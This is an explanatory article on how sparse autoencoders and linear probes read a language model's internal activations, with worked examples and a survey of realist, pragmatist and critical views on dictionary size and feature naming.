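# Sparse autoencoder features: how they are found without labels, how they are named, and how dictionary size changes them

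## What probes and sparse autoencoders do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites that state, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions. Its training data have no labels, so the directions start out unnamed, and people then try to work out what each one means. Researchers use an older tool, the probe, to test the same numbers for a single property they have named in advance. Both tools are used in interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

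### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation is a vector, so you can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries.

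The simplest way to start reading an activation is to look at one entry at a time. Researchers call an entry a neuron when it passes through its own nonlinear function. Some neurons in image classifiers track one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but this seems to be rare in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. You can't tell from its firing alone which of the four kinds of text was present.

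Properties may instead lie along directions that run across many neurons at once. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe an activation in general as a weighted sum,

x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

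where each w is the direction of one feature, meaning a property that the network represents, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input.

A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model represents more than n features by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up part of any feature whose direction overlaps with it. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, which helps keep the overlaps small. Many features are also sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so overlapping features seldom occur together and interfere less often.

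*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand, in which three features lie in a plane along vectors of length 1 that are 120° apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same zero vector as when none is present, so no method of reading it can tell the two cases apart.

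Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to see whether such arrangements arise by themselves. They gave a network five features of unequal importance but only two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the corresponding regime for larger networks as one with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

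Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy-model results would carry over. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can have other causes. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions turned 45° away from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues show that training can also favor polysemantic neurons. When a single on-off neuron helps to predict which of four equally common, mutually exclusive features is present, the loss is lower if it fires for two of them (about 0.7) than if it fires for one (about 0.8). On Shi and colleagues' reading of the literature, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

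### What a linear probe measures

To test whether a layer carries the information that a text is in French, a researcher collects activations from that layer and labels each one "French" or "not French". She then fits a vector w, called the fitted direction, and a number b so that w·x + b is positive for activations x labelled "French" and negative for the others. Together, w and b form the probe, and its score is the share of activations it classifies correctly among those not used in the fitting.

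Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method under that name. For several classes at once, they used softmax(Wx + b), where softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. They fitted W and b without changing the network. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error on held-out pictures fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest of sixteen blocks.

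A good score shows that a linear rule can read the property from the activation, but not that the network uses the property or that training put it there. Alain and Bengio also probed a handwritten-digit network before training, and its random layers alone lowered the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A poor score doesn't show that the property is missing from the activation. Shi and colleagues consider two rare on-or-off features that share a single dimension, one positive and the other negative. A linear readout can account for at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are, while a pair of ReLUs recovers both except on the few inputs where both are on.

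A probe can find only what a researcher has chosen to look for. Alain and Bengio put the general question as "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?", and the researcher has to fill in the blank. *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to language models that read program code, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example of a target.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

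An SAE needs no labels, because its only training target is the activation itself. The underlying mathematical problem is to take many signals and find a dictionary such that each signal is a sum of a few entries. Olshausen and Field studied this problem in 1997, under the name of sparse coding, as a possible account of the visual cortex. A 2018 study used sparse codes to interpret sentence embeddings, and Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the layers of a language model in 2021. The two papers that brought SAEs into wide use on language models appeared in 2023, from Cunningham and colleagues in September and from Bricken and colleagues in October. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies.

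The network has two parts. For an activation x with n entries, the encoder computes M new numbers,

f = σ(Ex + b)

and the decoder turns them back into a vector of n entries,

x̂ = Df + c = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is an activation function that sets most of the M numbers to zero. Each of the M units is called a latent and has two parts: a rule for when it fires (one row of E, one entry of b, and σ) and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction (one column of D, written d). The number f is the latent's activity on the current input. M is the dictionary size, or width, and is usually many times larger than n.

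Many combinations of the M numbers would rebuild x, because there are more unknowns than the n equations can determine. Bricken and colleagues explain that sparsity makes the problem solvable, since one can look for a combination with few active entries. Finding the best one exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the encoder above approximates it with a single multiplication followed by σ. Bricken and colleagues chose such a weak method partly because a layer of the language model can do about as much, and a stronger solver might find structure that the model itself cannot access. Shi and colleagues note that later work adopted this reasoning without testing it.

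Training adjusts the SAE to make a loss small, on average over a large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, where S grows with the amount of latent activity and λ sets the penalty's weight. For a given method and dictionary size, more sparsity usually means worse reconstruction (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*). The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the language model GPT-2 small. The largest has 98,304 latents and an L0 of about 44.

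Three designs account for much of the work on language models. They differ in σ and in the penalty.

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the design of both 2023 papers: σ replaces negative values with zero, and S is the sum of all activities. The penalty charges for the size of an activity as well as for its presence, so activities settle somewhat below the values that would rebuild x best.
- **TopK** keeps the K largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. L0 is then at most K by construction, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. The method for language models comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).
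- **JumpReLU**, the proposal of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero, values above it pass unchanged, and the penalty counts active latents directly, so different tokens can use different numbers of them.

With an L1 penalty, researchers usually hold each decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, halving every activity and doubling every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing x̂, making the penalty meaningless. In tests on the language model Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal L0. People and automated methods judged randomly chosen latents from the two about equally interpretable.

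### What training settles and what the researcher settles

Training sets E, D, b and c, as well as the thresholds in JumpReLU. Before training starts, researchers choose the model and layer, the place within the layer, the text that produces the activations, the sparsity level (through λ or K) and the dictionary size. The place is often the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

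Large public collections of SAEs cover many combinations of these choices. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did similar work on Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

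| SAEs by | Model and place | Training data | Dictionary sizes | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer language model, a layer of 512 neurons | 8 billion activations | 512 to 131,072 | L1 penalty |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream at layer 8 | 300 million tokens of web text | 768 to 98,304 | L0 of 35 to 44 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three places in every layer | 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE | 16,384 to about 1 million | several L0 levels |
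| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, three places in every layer | educational web text | about 16,000 and 65,000 | target L0 of 80 or 160 |

Dictionary sizes differ widely. Bricken and colleagues varied theirs by a factor of 256 on the same layer. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs as a multiple of the number of entries in the activation, and used a multiple of only 2 when they compared the interpretability of their latents with that of other methods. The loss is defined for any dictionary size M and does not determine which one to use. Shi and colleagues therefore use separate symbols for the width of the dictionary, which the researcher sets, and the number of features in the network, which nobody knows. Depending on the size chosen, some latents may never fire, and broad latents tend to give way to several narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

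### An example in two dimensions

An activation with two entries is enough to show the effect of adding a latent. Let x = (1.2, 1.6), let the constants in the decoder be zero, and let the SAE have two latents with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Activities of 1.2 and 1.6 rebuild x exactly. The L1 penalty is proportional to their sum, which is 2.8.

Suppose we add a third latent with direction (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. At an activity of 2.0, it reconstructs x exactly by itself, because 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). If its activity is t, between 0 and 2, the first two latents must supply 1.2 − 0.6t and 1.6 − 0.8t, so the total activity is 2.8 − 0.4t. This total is smallest, at 2.0, when t = 2 and the first two latents are inactive. The reconstruction is exact for every t in this range, so the penalty alone determines the outcome. A penalty on the number of active latents also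 favors using the third latent alone, since the count drops from two to one.

An ordinary ReLU encoder can make this switch. If the first latent has encoder weights (1, −3/4) and the second has (−4/3, 1), the first still has activity 1 on the input (1, 0) and the second still has activity 1 on (0, 1), but both are zero on (1.2, 1.6). If the third latent has weights (10/9, 10/9) and a constant of −10/9, its activity is 2 on (1.2, 1.6) and zero on the other two inputs. Each input then activates only one latent.

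The network under study and the first two decoder directions are the same before and after, but those two latents now fire on different inputs. A researcher who had interpreted the first latent as a detector of some property would now find it inactive on an input whose first entry is 1.2.

In the same example, the L1 penalty shrinks the third latent's activity. When only that latent is active, with activity f, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. For λ = 0.2, this gives f = 1.9, slightly below the value of 2 that rebuilds x exactly.

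Leask and colleagues give an example with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. It can also have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with one. The second dictionary is larger and its codes are sparser, but both describe the same nine pictures. Real training averages the loss over millions or billions of activations, so a combined latent is worth including only if the combination is common enough.

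### Latents and features

The example also shows why two words are necessary. "Latent" refers to a unit of the SAE, and "feature" to a property that the network itself represents. Lieberum and colleagues adopted this convention for Gemma Scope, whereas earlier papers, including Bricken and colleagues', used "feature" for both. In the example, the SAE has a latent along (0.6, 0.8), but the network may not have a feature in that direction. The activation (1.2, 1.6) would be the same whether it came from one feature at strength 2 or from two features, blue and square, that happened to occur together.

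The loss does not distinguish between them either. It rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovery of the network's real structure as a separate outcome that needs its own test. With artificial data, experimenters can compare the dictionary with the directions that generated the activations. In a language model, those directions are unknown. An SAE trained on one will return a dictionary of the chosen size even when the method's assumptions fail. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents, and its makers expect many of them to overlap.

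"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, a property that people understand, would exclude properties that a network uses but people don't yet understand. They leaned towards the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, but found it suggestive that similar latents appeared in different models.

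## Three views of what a learned dictionary contains

Bricken and colleagues could leave open whether networks are really made of features, because their latents were useful either way. The question matters more to someone who wants to rely on a dictionary to conclude, for instance, that a model has no feature for some dangerous behavior. Researchers have given three main answers. Realists hold that a network has features of its own and that a large enough dictionary comes close to them. Pragmatists treat the dictionary as a tool with no single correct size. Critics hold that SAEs discover less than their supporters claim, and are less free in what they discover. Few people hold any of these views in pure form.

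### Realism: the network has features, and larger dictionaries approach them

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that training a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of features. On this conjecture, many features come in clusters, and the network stores the members of a cluster along nearly the same direction because they have similar effects on its output. For example, a network might have several features for full stops, each for a different kind of text, that all make a space and a capital letter more likely to come next. If the dictionary has too few latents to give each of these features its own, a single, less specific latent covers the whole cluster.

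If this is right, a researcher doesn't need to know the correct number of features before starting, because a small dictionary gives a summary and a larger one adds detail. The conjecture also explains why some latents in the small dictionaries fired on every occurrence of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. A feature for this seemed pointless, since the network could have learned what follows a "P" without using that layer. In a larger dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" latents, each for a different context, and concluded that the single latent had merged features that the network represents separately.

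Realists have two main kinds of evidence. The first is that similar latents appear in different networks. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer language models that differed only in their random starting values, then trained a dictionary on each. For every latent in one dictionary, they found the latent in the other whose activity on the same text was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. Some latents also resembled neurons that researchers had found in models of a different design. The latents are therefore fairly reproducible, but this doesn't show that they are the networks' own features. Both models learned from the same text, and two SAEs with the same loss might divide up that text in the same way.

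The other kind of evidence comes from changing a latent's activity and watching the output. SAE training never uses the text the model then produces, so a predictable effect on that text is a separate check. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this check to Claude 3 Sonnet, then AI company Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. One latent fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Setting it to three times its highest normal activity on correct code made the model produce an error message, and setting it far below zero on faulty code made the model give the output that correct code would have had. When they set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal activity,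 the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues also report that the rarer a concept is in the data, the larger a dictionary seems to need to be to have a separate latent for that concept. A realist would expect this, since a small dictionary has room only for the features that reduce the loss most.

Templeton and colleagues make more cautious claims than this. They base the method on two hypotheses, that networks represent concepts as directions and that they do so in superposition, and introduce it with the words "If one believes these hypotheses". They call their set of latents incomplete and say they have no rigorous way to test whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computation. They judged dictionaries largely by the training loss because they lacked a better measure, and had little confidence that it was the best choice. They also warn against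 reading much into a latent for deception, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

### Pragmatism: the right dictionary depends on the task

Leask and colleagues state the realist hope more exactly. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members divides into smaller parts). On their evidence, small dictionaries leave out information that larger ones contain, and many latents in large dictionaries are compounds. They conclude that no single size gives a complete dictionary of atomic features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that works best for the task.

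Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they recommend looking for them by other methods. They also admit that their advice doesn't specify which dictionary size suits which task. They studied only two language models, and their largest dictionary was about 340 times smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. A realist could still hope that something changes at greater size, although they found that the problem of compounds was worse in larger dictionaries.

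Choosing a dictionary size to suit a task only makes sense if SAEs are good at that task. Leask and colleagues mention probing, steering (changing a model's activations to alter its output) and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend other methods for all three in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They wrote the paper after simple methods had outperformed SAEs in two large evaluations and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

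Peng and colleagues distinguish probing, steering and unlearning, where the researcher starts with a concept and acts on it, from discovery, where the concept is the result. They suggest two reasons why SAEs do badly when the concept is already known. First, a reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation, so a classifier that uses it starts at a disadvantage. Second, someone who wants a chatbot to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can ask it to instead of steering it. Classifiers and requests are of little help to a researcher who doesn't yet know which concept matters.

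Suppose a researcher wants to know why some news headlines attract more readers than others. She trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines and selects the latents whose activity best predicts readership. A language model then writes a short description of each latent, such as "protests or actions of dissent", and each description serves as a hypothesis about what readers click on. She can test this one without the SAE by marking which headlines are about protests and comparing their readership with that of the other headlines.

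In Peng and colleagues' view, this last step makes an imperfect latent acceptable. If the latent misses half of the headlines about protests, the researcher can still find out whether protests attract readers, whereas a detector with the same fault would miss half of what it was meant to catch. The step protects her against false hypotheses, but she can still overlook a concept if no latent led her to consider it.

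This use of an SAE doesn't require realism. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have, and express it in ordinary words. In the headline example, the researcher is studying headlines and their readers, so she doesn't need to know how the embedding model works inside. Success at such tasks is therefore weak evidence about a network's own features. Peng and colleagues also propose using SAEs to study models themselves, for example to find out which details of a job application affect a language model's hiring decisions. There too, the researcher can test a suggested detail by changing it and observing the decision.

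The version for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, is milder about other uses. Its title drops the advice not to act on known concepts. In the abstract, the phrase "even if SAEs may be less effective" at such tasks replaces a plainer concession. The claim that the distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones separates good results from bad no longer includes the word "cleanly".

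### Criticism: discovery is less free than it looks

Critics dispute the idea that an SAE, because it needs no labels, simply shows what is in the network. Some of them have developed supervised methods that compete with SAEs, while others have worked on SAEs themselves.

Their simplest objection is that a dictionary has a fixed number of latents, while the number of possible concepts may well be infinite. Every dictionary therefore leaves some concepts out, and nobody has shown that SAEs reliably select the ones that are most general, most common or most important to the network. If a concept has no latent, it may be missing from the network or only from the dictionary. A researcher can change the settings and train again, but if the concept still has no latent, she still can't tell which is the case.

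Critics also argue that supervision comes back in informally. A researcher who finds an SAE's latents disappointing changes the sparsity, the size or the training text and tries again until the latents look sensible. The loss contains no labels, but she has chosen the result partly by her own expectations. Bricken and colleagues' account shows how this can happen. They looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working, found none that satisfied them, and relied on several signs instead. The first on their list was whether the latents seemed interpretable when a person looked at them. That is a reasonable way to develop a new method, but interpretable latents are weaker evidence when researchers have selected for them.

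The third objection is about cost. Lieberum and colleagues report that training the Gemma Scope SAEs took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or about 6.3 × 10²² operations. A single processor performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 175,000 hours. At cloud prices of $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, that comes to between $210,000 and $350,000, excluding the cost of running the Gemma models or storing their activations. Probes are much smaller, so critics argue that thousands or even millions of them could cost less than one large SAE. The estimate looks less damaging when divided among the 400 or more SAEs in the collection, which cost less than $900 each on average and which other researchers can download for free. The comparison also leaves out the cost of labelling examples for all those probes.

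### The strong feature hypothesis

A deeper objection is that realists expect to find more than the evidence supports. There is good evidence that networks represent many properties as directions. Critics distinguish this modest claim from the strong feature hypothesis, which adds that a network computes only with such directions and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand by itself. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of latents would describe the whole computation. Safety researchers have suggested using such a catalogue to check a model feature by feature for anything dangerous. Finding many meaningful directions supports the modest claim but provides little evidence about what else the network contains.

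One problem is that there is no given list of simple concepts. It isn't clear, for example, whether a network should have separate features for "dog" and "greyhound", or represent a greyhound as a dog with certain qualities. Another problem is that some parts of a computation may have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a direction for such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would have trouble telling what it was for.

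A network may also act on knowledge that it doesn't store in any one place, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A system can't follow every rule by looking up a statement of it, because it would need a further rule for applying each statement. At some point it must simply behave in the right way. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favored it. The choice is easy to read, but there may be no variable that holds the reason for it. A language model could similarly pursue a goal through many small habits that add up to it, and a catalogue of directions would then have no entry for the goal.

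The conjecture about unlimited dictionary size has its own difficulty, because a large enough dictionary can give every training activation its own latent. Suppose the training set consists of N different activations x₁, x₂, …, x_N, all of length r, and the dictionary has N latents. Let latent i have decoder direction xᵢ/r and fire with activity r on xᵢ and on nothing else. A ReLU encoder can do this because xᵢ·xᵢ equals r², while xᵢ·xⱼ is smaller than r² for every other activation xⱼ, so a threshold between r² and the largest of those products picks out xᵢ alone. Each activation then has an exact reconstruction from one latent, which is the sparsest possible code.

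The L1 penalty favors this dictionary too. If x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where every direction has length 1 and no activity is negative, then the length of x can't exceed the sum of the activities:

r ≤ f₁ + f₂ + …

The dictionary with one latent per activation reaches this minimum. So if size is unlimited, the best dictionary for this loss is a list of the training data, whatever features the network has. Real dictionaries are far smaller than that, with at most millions of latents for billions of training activations, so the argument refutes only the literal form of the conjecture. A realist can still claim that some large but limited size is right, but then has to explain why training would recover the features at that size and how to tell when a dictionary has reached it.

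### How the three sides answer one another

Realists can accept much of what Leask and colleagues found. They expected small dictionaries to be incomplete, and they can blame the compounds in large ones on the sparsity penalty, which a better training objective might replace. The compounds would then be a flaw in present SAEs, not evidence against features. Realists can also answer the point about infinitely many concepts, because a dictionary has to cover only the features that one network represents, and a finite network can hold only a limited number of directions before interference makes them unreadable.

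Bricken and colleagues' best answer to the charge of informal supervision is a latent they didn't expect. They found three latents for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One fired mainly on the letters and another mainly on the digits, but the third made no obvious sense until they noticed that it responded to strings that encode ordinary text. They hadn't expected a small language model to make that distinction, so they would have had no reason to build a probe for it. A few such cases show that researchers' expectations don't determine everything in a dictionary, but they can't show how much of it those expectations have shaped.

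Pragmatists can tell realists that none of their own uses of a dictionary depends on a final list of features. They can tell critics that probes, though easy to train, don't solve the problem of discovery, because training a million probes requires naming a million concepts first. They can also admit that a researcher's choices influence the dictionary, as long as she tests the hypotheses she draws from it on evidence she didn't use to form them.

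Steering experiments can show that a direction affects the output in a sensible way, but critics point out that they can't show the direction is one of the network's basic units. In the earlier example, the network represents colors and shapes as separate features, while the dictionary has one latent for blue squares. Pushing an activation along that latent's direction would add both blue and square, so the output would change just as the latent's name predicts, even though the network has no feature for blue squares.

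Critics can reply to pragmatists that discovery needs a fair comparison too. A researcher could ask a language model to propose a thousand concepts and then test them all with probes, so an SAE has to find something that this simpler procedure would miss. Critics also have to be careful with their own methods, since they acknowledge that a sufficiently flexible supervised search can find apparent structure even in a network with random weights. Labels make clear what the researcher was looking for, but they don't guarantee that the network uses what she finds.

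### Three questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to labels, names and size, and on each of these the three positions lead to different expectations.

One question is whether training without labels finds properties that a researcher wouldn't have thought to look for. A realist expects it to, and expects larger dictionaries to include more and more of the properties for which there is independent evidence in the network. On Peng and colleagues' view, SAEs should do well when the concept is unknown and worse than simpler methods when it is known. If the critics are right, what an SAE finds will depend heavily on the researcher's choice of text and settings, and a supervised search through a long list of candidates should find most of the same properties.

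The three views differ on whether a short name can describe a latent correctly. Strong realism implies that most latents that match features have one correct description, which fits both the inputs that activate the latent and its effect on the output. Better methods of description should then produce names closer to it. Pragmatists expect a name to be good enough for some purposes and too vague or too narrow for others. Peng and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed method for explaining latents automatically, and they think the choice of method should depend on the task. Critics expect many names to fit the inputs that activate a latent most strongly but not its other inputs. They also expect some latents to have no good short name because their role makes sense only within the network's computation.

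Finally, the three views differ on whether any dictionary size is the correct one. Realists should expect some sign that a dictionary is large enough. For example, additional latents might stop capturing anything new, and separately trained dictionaries might begin to match. Pragmatists expect no such point and predict that the best size will vary by task. Critics expect larger dictionaries to keep dividing the data more finely. If growth seems to level off, they think the cause may be a lack of training data or computing power.

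## Whether learning without labels avoids the circularity of probes

The usual case for SAEs begins with the fact that a probe can only find the concept the researcher chose. SAE training uses no labels, so it seems to avoid this circularity. Whether it does depends on where labels cause the problem and whether researchers introduce them after training.

### The circle in probing

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents harmful intent. She decides what counts as harmful, collects harmful and harmless prompts, and fits a direction that separates the model's activations on the two sets. She then calls it the model's harmful-intent direction, but she chose that name before she looked at the model. If she had started with rudeness, the same procedure would have given her a rudeness direction.

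Probing is only partly circular, because a probe can fail. If its score on new prompts is no better than guessing, the researcher has learned that this kind of rule doesn't carry over. If it succeeds, she knows that the activations for the two sets of prompts differ in some consistent way. She still doesn't know whether any later layer uses that difference, or whether the network represents harmful intent as a single feature, since the fitted direction could be a blend of directions for violence, drugs, profanity and whatever else the harmful prompts have in common. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. They place a successful probe near the bottom, and a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behavior.

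Reasonable labels can also differ from the categories the network uses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and used a nonlinear probe to read the board from the model's activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later showed that a linear probe was enough if the labels were "mine" and "theirs", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

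The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let s be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when s·t = 1. If the activation holds s and t as two separate entries, a linear probe for "mine" only has to read s. For "black", no rule of the form w₁s + w₂t + b can get more than three of the four combinations right. A researcher who tried only "black" and "white" might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

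### Control tasks and untrained networks

Even the modest claim that a property is readable needs some care, because a probe can learn part of the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how large that part can be. They used ELMo, a language model that gives every word in a sentence a vector, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. "Cat" might always count as a verb, in every sentence. These tags reflect nothing about grammar, so a probe can do well only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

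selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored almost the same on the real tags, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the larger probe scored 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's two scores, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, the score on the real tags barely changed, but the score on the random tags fell to 80.6%.

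Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

A linear probe can get 71% on tags drawn at random because the vectors still carry the identity of each word and the probe has many parameters to adjust. A rule w·x + b in n dimensions has n + 1 parameters, enough to fit any labels on n + 1 activations, unless those activations lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension. For a layer with 1,024 entries, that is 1,025 examples. Testing on new sentences catches only some of this memorization, because the new sentences contain mostly the same words.

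Probes can also succeed on untrained networks, for a related reason. A layer with random weights still gives different inputs different activations, so much of the information in the input survives. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses no information, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. In Alain and Bengio's digit network, the random layers made the probe's task easier even though they had learned nothing about digits. Researchers can probe an untrained network to see how much of a score the input and architecture can account for, and train a probe on random labels to see how much memorization can account for.

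Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The control task is therefore best solved with a lookup table and has little in common with a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that gives the model the task as a prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe predict random labels, since the tags depend on word identity, which the representation contains.

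Researchers still use the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probing in general. Newer versions tailor the control to a specific shortcut the probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will help the model recover an answer. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. To test for this, researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

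A probe can pass such a control clearly enough to rule out memorizing. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for a parity task reached at least 99.97% accuracy with real labels and stayed within 0.2 points of 50% with shuffled ones. But the method is still circular, because the control only shows that the activations carry the property the researcher named. Any other property they carry would give the same result, including one that the network never uses.

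### What an SAE takes out of the circle

With an SAE, the researcher trains first and names a latent only after reading texts that activate it. She needs no list of concepts before training, and no labelled example influences the decoder directions. The SAE can therefore learn a latent for a property that nobody would have listed.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on the Othello network and on a similar one for chess. The interpretable latents mostly tracked the board from the viewpoint of the player about to move, for example "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". A researcher using black-and-white labels would have missed this distinction, and nobody had built it into the SAEs. Probes had already led other researchers to it, but the result shows that finding features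 before naming them can recover a category that an obvious choice of labels would hide.

Learning without labels doesn't solve the rest of the problem. Like a probe's score, a latent's activity shows that something can be read from the activation, but only an intervention can show that the network uses it. With ReLU, a latent fires by the same kind of rule as a linear probe, so it can be thought of as a probe whose weights are trained for reconstruction and sparsity instead of on labels. Whoever reads the texts still has to name the latent, and can only use concepts they already have or can build from those.

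Shi and colleagues cite experiments with an SAE counterpart to the untrained network. The SAEs' directions barely moved from their random starting values, yet the SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on these evaluations therefore doesn't show that training found the network's features, and neither does a good probe score.

### How human choices return

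The settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the training text, affect which concepts she can find. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for latents that would detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The Gemma Scope SAEs they used were originally trained on ordinary training text. Training them further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap between the SAEs and a linear probe. The original SAEs alone would have given the researchers a worse picture of what the same network represents.

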